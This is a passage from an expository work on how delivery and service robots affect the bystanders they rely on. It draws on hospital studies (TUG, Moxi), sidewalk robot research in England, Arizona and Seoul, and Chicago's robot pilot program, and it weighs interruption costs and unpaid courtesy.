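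The doorway calculation supports giving a robot priority when its task is urgent, such as carrying an emergency drug, but it doesn't support giving robots priority in general. A human courier carrying the same drug would have the same claim to priority, because the claim comes from the patient's need for the drug.

Expecting people to let every robot go first would therefore be a poor way to help the medicine robot, because it would help every lunch robot just as much. People need to be able to tell the two apart, which will be hard if companies can program any robot to announce that it is in a hurry, as the elevator robot did when delivering a meal. Sirens avoid this problem because only certain vehicles may use them, and a signal for urgent robots would need a similar restriction.

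### Choosing whom to interrupt

A robot that needs help can often choose whom to ask, while one that asks for priority has little choice because it needs the person in its way to move. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied this choice with the CoBots, robots that ran errands in a Carnegie Mellon University building. CoBots had no arms, so they needed someone to press the elevator buttons. They could wait at the elevator for a person who was going to press them anyway, or go and interrupt someone in an office.

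The researchers first surveyed 50 people about what the robot should do. When there was a chance of finding someone at the elevator, participants said in 60% of cases that the robot should look there before trying an office, and 80% said they would be more willing to leave their office if it had done so. They were also less willing to help again if someone else was at the elevator when they arrived, making their trip unnecessary. Only 47% would then help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if no one else was there.

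Rosenthal and Veloso turned these preferences into a formula for the expected cost of asking at each office. If the robot knows who is in and we leave out some smaller terms, the cost is

*T* + *A* + *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

*T* is the cost of the robot's trip to the office, *A* is the cost of interrupting the person, and *p* is the chance that they agree. *H* is the cost of the helper's walk to the elevator, and *F* is the cost of looking for someone else.

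Suppose a robot at an elevator can ask a busy person in a nearby office or a person with free time farther away. The busy person loses 60 seconds to the interruption, has a 50% chance of agreeing, and would lose another 20 seconds walking. The other person loses 10 seconds to the interruption, has a 75% chance of agreeing, and would lose 40 seconds walking. The robot takes 20 seconds to reach the first office and 60 to reach the second, and a refusal delays it by 120 seconds. It could also wait about 300 seconds for someone to come to the elevator, who would lose only 5 seconds.

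| Option | Robot's expected loss | Other person's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the busy person nearby | 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 s | 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70 s |
| Ask the free person farther away | 60 + 0.25 × 120 = 90 s | 10 + 0.75 × 40 = 40 s |
| Wait at the elevator | 300 s | 5 s |

With a bystander weight of 1, the totals are 150, 130 and 305, so the robot should ask the person who has time. It should disturb the busy person only if the weight is below 1/3, and wait at the elevator, however long that takes, only if the weight is above 6. Rosenthal and Veloso's formula has no separate bystander weight, so *A* and *H* already include the designer's view of how much an interruption matters.

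The robot can try one option first and switch to another later. The CoBot program always went to the elevator first and waited there for a limited time before trying an office. The limit came from a classic puzzle about whether to rent or buy skis when you don't know how often you will ski. The solution is to rent until you have spent the price of a pair, and then buy, so that you never pay more than twice what you needed to. In the example, going to the best office counts as 130 seconds, including other people's time, so the robot would wait 130 seconds at the elevator before going there. If the designer counted other people's time three times over, both the office's total and the wait would rise to 210 seconds, but the robot would still get help eventually.

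In simulations, a robot that only waited took an average of 5 minutes to find help on one floor and 10 on another. A robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under 3 minutes but interrupted someone every time. The combined method's times fell between those two, and it visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one.

In a trial with a real CoBot, the robot at first waited only about a minute for help at the elevator, because people were curious and followed it around. Waits were much longer once the novelty wore off, so early results may understate how long a robot will wait for help.

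Nanavati and colleagues had their robot learn how helpful each person was. It performed about 1.5 times as well as robots with simpler models, and it received more help while asking less often. It did this partly by avoiding people who tended to refuse, which spares them but can leave the people most willing to help with most of the requests. Rosenthal and Veloso's formula offers some protection because it accounts for how recently and how often a person has helped. The people in these offices might also use the robot themselves, which makes it fairer to ask them than a stranger on the street. Even so, one participant in the virtual office thought the robot should ask only employees who were responsible for it.

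### Robots stuck on the street

Sidewalk robots need help from people who have no connection to them. Yu and colleagues describe earlier reports of pedestrians clearing obstacles for stuck robots and pushing them out of heavy snow. A shopkeeper in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that when a parked bike blocks a robot, "it just waits until someone moves it."

Yu and colleagues wanted a robot to be able to get help without pressuring anyone. They built what looked like a delivery robot, which hidden operators steered, and stopped it in front of a leaf-covered puddle on a university campus in Sydney. A pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open on top. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the problem and a request for help. Most helpers simply told the robot it was safe to go on.

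People helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours, or about once every half hour. The team's estimates of foot traffic suggest that roughly 13,000 people walked past in that time, so the robot got help about once for every 450 passersby. Most people did not notice it. The researchers added a waving flag and later a two-note beep, which drew more glances but no significant increase in help. At the busiest location, people helped 4 times in 2.5 hours without the beep and 6 times in 3 hours with it. About 5,000 people passed during those 3 hours, so hundreds may have heard the beep for each one who helped.

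The team interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on. Nine had not realized that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it was in trouble but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified to help.

Yu and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which a robot asked passersby aloud for directions and got them in only 36 of about 100 interactions. Nearly everyone who looked through the lenses went on to help, but these people had already chosen to approach, while the talking robot picked people who were busy with something else. The talking robot got far more help per passerby, but it interrupted nearly two people who gave no directions for each one who did. The silent lenses disturbed almost nobody. However, a robot using them may wait half an hour for a curious stranger, so they suit only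 deliveries that can wait, unlike a hot meal.

People who did help mostly enjoyed it. Ten said they trusted the robot more afterward, and one said they trusted it less. They had all chosen to get involved, so their answers are weak evidence of how others would feel if a robot stopped them. The way a robot asks can also affect how willing people are to help. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), participants were most willing when the robot made the request playful and least willing when it presented the help as work. The difference was clearest when the robot was stuck and needed a push.

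A playful request may make the push more pleasant, but the person is still doing unpaid work for the robot's owner. Yu and colleagues raise this concern and note that robots unsure how to proceed currently rely on remote supervisors. The company pays supervisors but not passersby, so it has a reason to prefer a passerby's help even when a supervisor could solve the problem faster.

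## Delivery robots in hospitals

Hospital robots also rely on people nearby, but most of these people are employees who are supposed to benefit. A robot that carries linen, medicine or blood samples can save nurses and porters a walk, but it also takes up corridor space and needs their attention while they are busy with other work.

### The same robot on two wards

The founding study, *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), is an ethnography of a hospital's use of an autonomous delivery robot, based on observing people at work and talking to them about it. Post-partum units, which care for mothers and newborns, fitted the robot into their routine, while medical units resisted it.

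The robot, called TUG, announced its deliveries aloud and behaved the same way everywhere. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a popular account of the research, quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called it "my buddy." On the oncology ward, a member of the nursing staff who was on the phone told it to shut up and threatened to kick it in the camera, and some staff did kick it.

TUG could interrupt more work in the oncology ward than in the post-natal unit, and it helped the oncology staff less. Boinot (2010) explains in *A robot as a co-worker?*, a short summary of the study, that oncology staff often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room. TUG came at fixed times and needed someone to load its linen, so if everyone was away, the linen was not moved. The post-natal unit had fewer emergencies and a maintenance worker who was always there to load the robot.

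Heavy traffic and clutter in the corridors of the medical units caused breakdowns. One employee who stood aside for patients found it insulting that the robot "just barrels right on."

The robot's announcement would have been about as long and as loud on both wards, so its behavior alone is a poor guide to how much it disrupts people. But the wards differed in patients, workload and use of space, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

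More recent observations suggest that difficult conditions are common. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), a researcher spent 53 hours watching nursing staff in several kinds of unit at a New England medical center. Every unit had clutter and cramped spaces, and staff often had to switch tasks quickly. The team concludes that robots currently suit background work best. But it saw few robots in use, so its findings describe the conditions robots would face rather than their effects.

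### What an interruption costs

*Robot, Uninterrupted* (Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes. At that rate, a worker would be interrupted 120 times in a 12-hour shift. Each time, they have to decide whether to respond and later remember where they left off. The research links interruptions to more clinical errors, more unfinished tasks, and more stress and fatigue. Some of this may be due to workload, since departments with many interruptions are probably also busy. Interruptions are also useful, because staff rely on them to share urgent news about patients.

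The cost of an interruption in seconds is roughly

*a* + *r* + *p* × *e*,

where *a* is the time spent attending to it, *r* is the time needed to pick up the task again, *p* is the added chance of a mistake and *e* is the time it takes to correct one. Suppose a robot announces a delivery to a nurse who is either restocking gloves or counting tablets. (The numbers are invented.)

| Part of the cost | Restocking gloves | Counting tablets |
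|---|---|---|
| Listening to the robot | 3 s | 3 s |
| Picking up the task again | 2 s | 30 s |
| Correcting possible mistakes | 0 s | 2% × 600 s = 12 s |
| Total | 5 s | 45 s |

If the nurse will finish counting in 20 seconds and then go back to restocking, a robot that waits loses 20 seconds and saves the nurse 40, so waiting is worthwhile at any bystander weight above 0.5. If the nurse is restocking the whole time, waiting saves the nurse no time. The example covers only mistakes that someone catches in time, not the far more serious ones that reach a patient.

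Timing also affects whether people want to respond. Matsumoto and colleagues interviewed two emergency physicians and reviewed earlier research. They found that staff consider how critical their task is, how far along they are, how the interruption affects patient flow, and who is asking. The team then had 12 physicians pretend to steer a robot through an ultrasound scan while colleagues interrupted with news such as a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure. Participants could ignore each interruption, and an on-screen reminder helped them resume the scan if they had left it. The study was about interruptions from people, but a robot that announces linen the moment it arrives ignores all the factors staff consider.

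### Calls to staff who are already busy

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) point out in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* that every robot delivery requires help from people. Someone has to load the robot, someone has to receive the item, and after some deliveries someone has to clean the robot. They simulated two robots working alongside transporters, the employees who carry things around a hospital. The simulation was based on 33,079 requests recorded at a university hospital in Freiburg, Germany.

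In one model, a robot saves a person the time spent carrying an item but adds about 2 minutes of coordination when someone loads it. Blood samples and other specimens add 2 more minutes for cleaning. Sending a specimen by robot therefore saves staff time only if carrying it would take more than about 4 minutes, which is enough to walk about 290 meters at the model's pace of 72 meters a minute. The actual threshold is higher, because a second person also has to walk to the robot at the other end. These times are assumptions, and a robot that is quicker to load would save time on shorter trips.

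A dispatch program decided which requests to give to the robots. When it was set to minimize late deliveries, 46% of the robots' trips began when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% when it chose trips at random. This is presumably because a robot seems most useful when all the transporters are busy, but that is also the worst time for it to need a person's help.

The researchers then let the program use a robot only when idle workers could serve it. This halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, but mostly because the robots made fewer trips. Average lateness was lowest with no robots. But transporters in the model spent only about a fifth of their time on deliveries, so robots might do better at a hospital that is short of transporters.

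### Fourteen robots in Washington State

In 2023 MultiCare, a hospital system in Washington State, introduced Moxi, a 5-foot, 300-pound robot made by Diligent Robotics. *More Than a Helper*, by MultiCare executives Busick and Jackson, reported that the robots made 9,955 deliveries in three and a half months and saved staff 4.92 million steps. That is about 494 steps per delivery, or roughly five minutes of walking.

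Nurses told reporters for Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that Moxi got lost, had trouble with elevators and eventually needed a handler to go with it. A robot that someone has to walk with saves no steps. Nurses at Good Samaritan Hospital did not trust it to get blood samples to the laboratory in time. At Tacoma General, a robot wedged a nurse into the corner of an elevator, so she had to ride to its floor and back down to her own. In *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, a mock obituary from the Washington State Nurses Association (WSNA), Nodell (2026) reports that members at both hospitals found the robots annoying and often in the way.

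MultiCare had 14 robots in five hospitals at the program's peak. Good Samaritan stopped using them in July 2024. Tacoma General stopped in August 2025, when managers told staff that use had not been "extensive." According to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, MultiCare's spokesman explained that the robots' cost did not match how much the hospitals used them.

Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in January 2026, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. If MultiCare paid that much and an hour of a nurse's time costs $60, the robots would have had to save each hospital roughly 9 to 18 hours of nursing time a day to cover their cost. At five minutes saved per delivery, that is about 110 to 220 deliveries a day at each hospital. The executives' figures work out to about 94 deliveries a day across all the pilot hospitals.

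Both sides had reasons to be biased. The executives had chosen the robots, and the nurses were asking for more staff in contract negotiations when the robots arrived. But managers and nurses agree that the robots got little use. The complaints help explain why, since a nurse who expects to rescue the robot will carry the item instead.

A robot's usefulness also depends on what equipment the hospital already has. Seattle Met (2023) noted that Tacoma General already had a pneumatic tube system for sending small items quickly, while MultiCare's Deaconess Hospital did not. Nurses at Tacoma General therefore had less to gain from sharing their corridors with Moxi. Diligent's chief executive told Proof News that Moxi handles bulkier loads and trips with several stops, which tubes can't handle.

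### Benefits at other hospitals

Diligent itself reports much more favorable figures: nearly 100 robots at more than 25 hospital systems and over 1.3 million completed tasks. BD (2026), a medical technology company, announced in December that it and Diligent were exploring uses for the robots in pharmacies. When Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had used Moxi whether they still did, five confirmed that they did and the others did not respond.

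The number of tasks robots complete doesn't show whether staff gained time they could use. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes in its discussion of scheduling that an automated trip does not necessarily free a continuous stretch of time for patient care. If staff save only five minutes at a time, other work may fill those minutes.

*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems* cites a 2011 study at an academic medical center where the TUG robot shortened the time between checking a medication and delivering it. It also cites a pilot in which the Moxi robot delivered medication four times faster than staff, but the staff figure was anecdotal. Of the 40 studies of hospital robots reviewed in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, 19 found that useful help from robots improved employees' attitudes, and several of those reported that it reduced their workload. In the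 Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*, a manager who oversaw TUG robots at two Missouri hospitals said that they freed up time and that co-workers had gotten used to them.

Other hospitals saw no such gain. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a seven-month trial on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot combined with a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. These results make it plausible that delivery robots help at some hospitals, but a hospital would need to measure its own staff's time to know whether they help there.

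### When one group benefits and another makes way

Delivery robots may benefit a hospital overall while only making work harder for some employees. In 2016, a Danish hospital installed robots in its basement to haul heavy carts for the kitchen staff. Porters, who drove trucks through the same narrow hallways, did not benefit from them. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees and watched two robots at work for *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*. The robots moved slowly, often in the middle of the hallway, and stopped whenever someone came close. It was not uncommon for frustrated workers to switch them off, lock them in rooms or pour food into them.

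The kitchen staff then lost out too. Eight of the 16 the researchers interviewed did the robots' work themselves because they could not rely on the robots. Robots that saved the kitchen, say, 60 minutes a day and delayed porters by 40 would save the hospital 20 minutes overall, but only if the porters put up with the delay. Even the kitchen might have been better off if the robots had given way to the porters' trucks.

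The porters were clearly bystanders, but nurses are harder to classify. MultiCare chose Moxi after nurses said in listening sessions that they spent too much time on chores such as fetching supplies. They had asked for relief, but not necessarily for a robot. At the launch, the union's executive director, quoted in WSNA's *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day*, did not oppose Moxi in principle but objected to introducing new technology without involving nurses.

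A nurse may send the robot on one trip and be a bystander on the next. If nurses switch roles often enough, the inconvenience may even out among them, which rarely happens between pedestrians and the strangers whose lunches a robot delivers.

A robot can also inconvenience patients in ways that staff hardly notice. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, nurses found it acceptable for a robot to be slow at simple jobs such as delivering items, but patients had long waits, which a survey of nurses alone would have missed.

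### Adjusting to the ward, the hour and the person

An interruption takes more minutes on an oncology ward than on a post-natal one, but a lost minute matters as much on either. It is clearer to give bystanders the same weight on both wards and change the estimated harm, as with the robot carrying an emergency drug. A better reason to change the weight is that some people get nothing in return for being disrupted, as with the Danish porters.

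The tablet example shows how much a robot could gain by adjusting. Suppose 30% of the staff it meets on a calm ward are in the middle of a task like counting tablets, and 60% on a busy ward. The table gives the average combined time lost per delivery, counting the robot's seconds and the nurse's equally.

| Ward | Announce at once | Always wait 20 s | Wait only if the nurse is counting |
|---|---|---|---|
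| Calm | 17 s | 25 s | 11 s |
| Busy | 29 s | 25 s | 17 s |

A robot that knows only which ward it is on should announce itself at once on the calm ward and wait on the busy one. If it could also tell what the nurse was doing, it would save another 6 seconds per delivery on the calm ward and 8 on the busy one.

A robot can adjust to the ward and the hour with only a map, a clock and someone to keep the settings up to date. Recognizing what a person is doing is much harder. A robot might detect a phone call, but a nurse silently counting tablets can look idle. Siwek and Świetlicka's dispatch program avoided this problem by using reports of which workers were available. That works better for transporters, who get their jobs from a dispatcher, than for nurses, who may switch tasks several times without logging the change.

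The robot could also leave the timing to the nurse. It could park out of the way, turn on a light and wait for someone to reach a natural pause, if the ward has room. This would work for linen, but an urgent drug would still need a spoken call. If the robot spoke only for urgent deliveries, staff would also know which ones can wait. Many hospital alarms don't make this clear, according to *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems*, because their volume and tone may not match their urgency.

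## How pedestrians make room for sidewalk delivery robots

Pedestrians who meet a delivery robot on a sidewalk usually step around it, whereas frustrated workers at the Danish hospital sometimes switched off the robots that got in their way. The pedestrians step aside so quickly that hardly anyone notices, and researchers have had to replay video to see who moved for whom.

### How the robots travel

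The Starship robots that Pelikan and colleagues filmed in England are knee-high, weigh about 35 kilograms and have six wheels, which move in pairs to climb curbs. A customer orders through an app and chooses a delivery point inside an area the company has mapped. After someone at the shop loads the robot, it navigates using cameras, ultrasonic sensors and satellite positioning. On empty stretches it moves faster than people walk.

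The map includes permanent features such as crossings and lamp posts, but not everything that turns up on a given day. Scaffolding held up one robot for a minute. On collection day, trash bins repeatedly stopped another, for 30 seconds to more than a minute each time.

When the software can't handle a situation, a person has to step in. In a pilot program in Pittsburgh, an operator at first stayed near each robot, and later only a remote operator watched it. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues report in *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023) that some problems, such as a wheel caught in a crack, still needed someone on the spot. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found that operators in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots on foot, ready to change the robots' route or speed. A pedestrian therefore can't tell whether software or a person is making the robot keep coming.

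### Ten seconds outside a restaurant

Pelikan and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of video in Milton Keynes and Northampton over three days. Sometimes they placed an order and followed the robot from the shop. They studied accommodation work, the small adjustments bystanders make so that a robot can carry on. In one example, a worker delivering food to a restaurant was putting out traffic cones around an open basement door.

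1. The worker sees a robot coming and pulls a trolley out of its way.
2. The robot stops and then turns right. The worker watches it and shifts position.
3. The robot starts to roll forward, and the worker pulls the trolley in further.
4. The robot turns briefly left, then right again, toward the trolley. The worker pulls in the trolley's front end.
5. The robot now has room to pass. The worker goes back to the cones but looks up again to check that it clears the trolley.

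In about ten seconds, the worker moved the trolley three times and delayed placing a cone, and other pedestrians changed course to avoid the robot. The company's record of the trip would probably show only a short stop.

In another clip, a window cleaner stops working and clears a space for a robot. People normally speed up when someone lets them through, but the robot seems to slow down, perhaps because the gap is narrow. The cleaner says "hurry up" and gives it a little kick. Someone who saw only the kick, and not the cleaner making room, might record it as abuse of a robot.

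Two people walking side by side drop into single file to make room for a robot and squeeze past a lamp post at the curb. Neither seems to think much of it. Another pedestrian is walking behind a robot, matching its speed, and has to throw out an arm for balance when it brakes abruptly at some markings on the ground. The researchers saw many stops like this and experienced some themselves.

### Counting who steps aside

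The English clips show what people do but not how often they do it. *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022) examines frequency using 187 hours of video from mealtimes and class changes, recorded over five days at ten busy places on the Northern Arizona University campus.

To find close encounters, the researchers measured post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. If a robot clears a spot and a student steps onto it two seconds later, the post-encroachment time is two seconds. The researchers counted encounters with a gap of up to five seconds, leaving out any that people had started on purpose. They found 201, of which 169 involved pedestrians.

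| Who reached the spot first | Encounters | Pedestrian swerved | Pedestrian stopped or changed speed | Pedestrian did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 95 | 51 | 6 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 74 | 54 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 169 | 105 | 8 | 56 |

Two-thirds of the pedestrians adjusted, nearly always by swerving. The team classed 38 of these encounters as dangerous because the gap was 1.5 seconds or less. In 12 of them the gap was zero, meaning the person either collided with the robot or had part of their body directly above it.

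The robots adjusted almost as often as people did. The study's totals imply that the robots changed speed or direction in about 60% of all encounters, mostly by stopping or slowing.

Close encounters were uncommon, though. If the footage was spread evenly over the ten sites, about 3,000 robots passed the cameras, and about one in 18 came this close to a pedestrian. But this method misses people who curve gently around a robot well in advance, as most of those who changed direction in the underground passage in Ulm did.

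In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) recorded 25 pedestrians meeting delivery robots in West Hollywood. Eleven veered, five stopped or slowed, and nine did neither, so 64% adjusted, close to the share in Arizona. On narrow sidewalks (less than 2 meters wide), people moved aside by an average of 2 meters, so some must have left the sidewalk. But Marohn also describes 64% of reactions as neutral, with no significant adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. A sample of 25 is also too small to establish a rate.

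In Pittsburgh, Weinberg and colleagues watched robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and saw no collisions or near collisions. The routes had few pedestrians, and the robots stopped when people came close. However, incident reports from the whole six-month pilot included a collision with a seated café customer and seven cases of people kicking a robot.

The Pittsburgh observers also saw how a disruption can spread to other people. A woman with two barking dogs stepped into the street to get them away from a robot. A cyclist had to swerve around her, and two people walking behind her slowed down. The robot affected four people, but a count of those who moved aside for it would have included only the woman.

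Residents placed only nine orders during the pilot, so the company ran 1,400 simulated deliveries with empty robots to create more encounters with pedestrians. No customer is waiting for an empty robot, so it should give way to pedestrians even if the company gives little weight to disrupting them. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to a robot returning from a delivery, because a delay only makes it late for its next job.

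### People who don't mind and people who don't say

These studies show that people tolerate delivery robots in that they keep walking and rarely protest, perhaps because they don't mind or because complaining isn't worth the trouble. Hardeman (2021), in *Encounters with a seemingly autonomous sidewalk delivery vehicle*, interviewed 46 walkers who had unexpectedly met a robot on a footpath. Very few had felt threatened, and most accepted such robots being there. They disagreed about who should have priority, however, so someone who accepts a robot on the path may still think it should give way.

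A pedestrian's lack of reaction is also hard to interpret. In Arizona, the robot reached the spot before the pedestrian in 28 of the dangerous encounters, and in half of those the pedestrian did not react. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that some may not have noticed the robot, in which case their apparent calm would be poor evidence that they felt at ease.

The same team surveyed 522 people on the campus in April 2022, three years after the robots arrived. About 71% said they had changed their path because of a robot at least once. As pedestrians, 61% felt comfortable sharing paths with robots and 12% felt uncomfortable. The survey helps distinguish these two groups, who look alike on video.

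| Had changed path for a robot | Comfortable | Neutral | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (370 people) | 57% | 31% | 11% |
| No (132 people) | 73% | 14% | 13% |

About one in nine of the people who had made way for a robot felt uncomfortable around robots. Those who had made way were more likely than others to feel neutral rather than comfortable, but no more likely to feel uncomfortable. This suggests that making way is a small matter for most people.

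The share of people who mind could well be higher among ordinary bystanders. The team recruited respondents in the two student unions where the robots pick up food, and 76% had ordered from one. Those who ordered at least twice a month were more comfortable watching a video of a near miss, so people who never order may be less comfortable. The survey also asked about comfort, so it could have missed people who felt comfortable but resented having to move.

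Some pedestrians stop out of curiosity when they first meet a robot. In Pittsburgh, a mother and four children gathered around one for more than a minute and blocked the sidewalk. These delays should become rarer as robots become familiar.

The largest recent study, by Cheon and Shin, is more informative about daily encounters. They spent over 120 hours in two districts of Seoul where robots had operated for more than a year, and interviewed over 30 people on the street. In their companion paper, they describe office workers who considered the robot a nuisance on the way to lunch but patted it affectionately on the way back. A survey at noon could therefore get quite different answers from one at one o'clock. The workers' change in attitude also suggests that a second of delay bothers people more when they are in a hurry, which is a reason for robots to take more care to avoid delaying people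 at noon.

People who worked on the street were mostly not bothered by the robots. Passersby called the robots cute, but the workers used the word *giteukhada*, which means something like "admirable" and often describes a junior person who works hard. This is good evidence that familiarity doesn't have to lead to resentment, but the interviews would have missed anyone who disliked the robots enough to take another street.

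Familiarity also makes the effort harder to see. One cargo driver knew that two robots came by together at lunchtime, so he moved his cart aside for them. On camera, the robots would seem to pass through a clear space without disturbing anyone.

### A year of small delays

None of these studies measured how much time pedestrians lose to delivery robots in a year, but a rough calculation shows which quantities matter. Suppose that:

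- a fleet of 30 robots, the size that Northern Arizona University started with, makes 10 deliveries per robot per day on 300 days a year, for a total of 90,000 deliveries;
- a robot meets 20 pedestrians on each round trip, and two-thirds of them adjust, as in the close encounters in Arizona;
- each person who adjusts loses 2 seconds.

The yearly total is then

90,000 × 20 × 2/3 × 2 = 2,400,000 seconds,

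or about 667 hours. That is about 27 seconds per delivery. If a pedestrian's time is worth $20 an hour, each delivery takes 15 cents' worth of it, compared with the $1.99 that customers on the campus paid for delivery.

If 10,000 people share the total delay equally, each loses only 4 minutes a year. In practice, the delay will be uneven, and a street worker who makes way 20 times a day, 250 days a year, loses about 2.8 hours.

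The least certain assumption is the number of encounters. If only very close encounters delay people, and there is one per trip instead of 20, the total falls to 33 hours. Rare long delays could also matter more than their effect on the average would imply. If one trip in 20 holds someone up for a minute, that alone adds 75 hours. Any delay that human couriers would have caused instead should be subtracted.

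The robot could adjust instead. Suppose it has to slow down for 4 seconds to save a pedestrian 2 seconds. When the robot is carrying an order, this is worthwhile only if the bystander weight is above 2. On the way back, if a second of the empty robot's time matters a quarter as much, slowing down is worthwhile if the weight is above 0.5. A company that counts pedestrians' time the same as its customers' should therefore have its robots keep going on the way out and make way on the way back.

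### Ordinary courtesy or unpaid work

People on sidewalks make room for each other, and one view is that a robot may rely on the same courtesy. The English videos partly support this, because people got past the robots the same way they got past each other, such as by dropping into single file. Human couriers also benefit when others step aside, and few people would call that unpaid work.

But a pedestrian who steps aside for a stranger can expect strangers to do the same, and the person let through usually hurries. Pelikan and colleagues argue that accommodation implies this reciprocity, and that designers have to find a way for robots to provide it. A robot can therefore fairly rely on pedestrians' courtesy only if it returns that courtesy.

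The Arizona robots seem to have done roughly that, if every stop counts as making room. Counting every stop is generous, because a sudden stop can trip the person behind. The robots in Seoul rarely moved aside for people. The two studies used different methods, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, the argument from courtesy is much weaker for a robot that honks at a person when it could have gone around.

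The opposing view is that the company is getting free work from the public. Weinberg and colleagues cite an Estonian study in which some social media commenters made this complaint about people who freed robots from snow. Cheon and Shin go further and count pedestrians' yielding as part of the human effort behind every successful delivery. The restaurant worker who moved the trolley, for example, was doing work for someone else's business during working hours.

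As with the airport cleaning robots, people's cooperation is only weak evidence that a delivery robot behaves well. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately steered a robot without reacting to people. People still tended to avoid the robot or stop to look at it.

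In the yearly example, pedestrians contribute 27 seconds of effort per delivery. If a human courier would need 15 minutes, the company avoids paying for about 33 times as much work as it gets from pedestrians. Its savings would therefore come almost entirely from the courier's wages, so it is an exaggeration to say that the business runs on the public's unpaid effort. But this also weakens the company's case for making people move, since it could spare pedestrians much of those 27 seconds and still keep most of its savings.

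The complaint that people do free work for robots is strongest where they have no practical way to refuse. Some shop owners in Seoul stop accepting robot orders when they get too busy, but pedestrians outside, who are often in a hurry at the same time, can't turn the robots away.

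## City rules for sidewalk delivery robots

Pedestrians have no practical way to refuse a delivery robot, but their city can keep out a whole fleet or set conditions on it. The city can also deal with problems that no single robot causes, such as too many robots on one block. Chicago, for example, let the robots in as an experiment, and residents are still arguing about the results.

### How Chicago let the robots in

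Chicago Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a pilot program in July 2022 for "personal delivery devices", the usual legal term for these robots. The city's press release, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), explains that the city first had to change its code to allow them on sidewalks and in crosswalks. Each company would then need an emerging business permit, which is meant for businesses that fit no existing license. The permit lasts two years, can't normally be renewed, and restricts the robots to certain zones.

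The city's transportation commissioner wanted to know whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users." The robots would fail a literal version of this test if even one person stepped aside for them. A workable test would need a limit, such as how many seconds pedestrians may be delayed for each car trip avoided, but the announcement didn't include one.

Coco Robotics began deliveries in December 2024, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). Its permit was due to expire less than six months later, and an alderman proposed extending it for two years. McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, quotes a city spokesperson who said the extension would allow more time "to test the viability" of Coco's business. Viability is a different question from the commissioner's, since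 a viable business can still inconvenience a lot of people.

Serve Robotics followed Coco into Chicago in September 2025. By February 2026 the two companies had 100 robots in the city, half of them Coco's, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). The program ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

### Complaints and a blocked sidewalk

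Josh Robertson, who lives in Chicago's Lincoln Park neighborhood, enjoyed the robots until his family first had to step out of the way of one. He started the petition *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (No Sidewalk Bots, 2025), which asks the city to pause the program until it has released findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. By mid-February 2026, it had more than 3,600 signatures, and over 900 people had filled in its optional field for incidents.

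The companies, by contrast, reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Both counts could be accurate. The petition attracts people who dislike the robots, and some used the incident field to express worries about surveillance. The companies' count leaves out ordinary disruption. If one pedestrian per mile had to step aside, the robots would have caused nearly 30,000 disruptions, none of which would count as a safety incident.

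The companies have to pay for some of the damage their robots cause. When a Serve robot and a Coco robot shattered the glass of two bus shelters within a week in 2026, the city held the companies responsible for the repairs. It has no similar way to charge them for the time people lose at a blocked sidewalk.

On Monday, August 31, 2026, a woman out for a run filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk in Lincoln Park. Coco told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that a "sidewalk deployment error" had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. The company said it cleared the robots within minutes, fixed the routing problem and added safeguards, and it apologized for the inconvenience. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported that residents responded by venting frustration about sidewalk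 traffic jams.

Making each robot more considerate might not have prevented this. Suppose a sidewalk is 3 meters wide and each robot takes up 60 centimeters. Three robots side by side leave 1.2 meters free, but a fourth leaves only 60 centimeters, which is too narrow for most wheelchairs. The fourth robot takes up no more room than the first but does far more harm, and a robot that considers only its own effect on the next pedestrian may not account for that difference.

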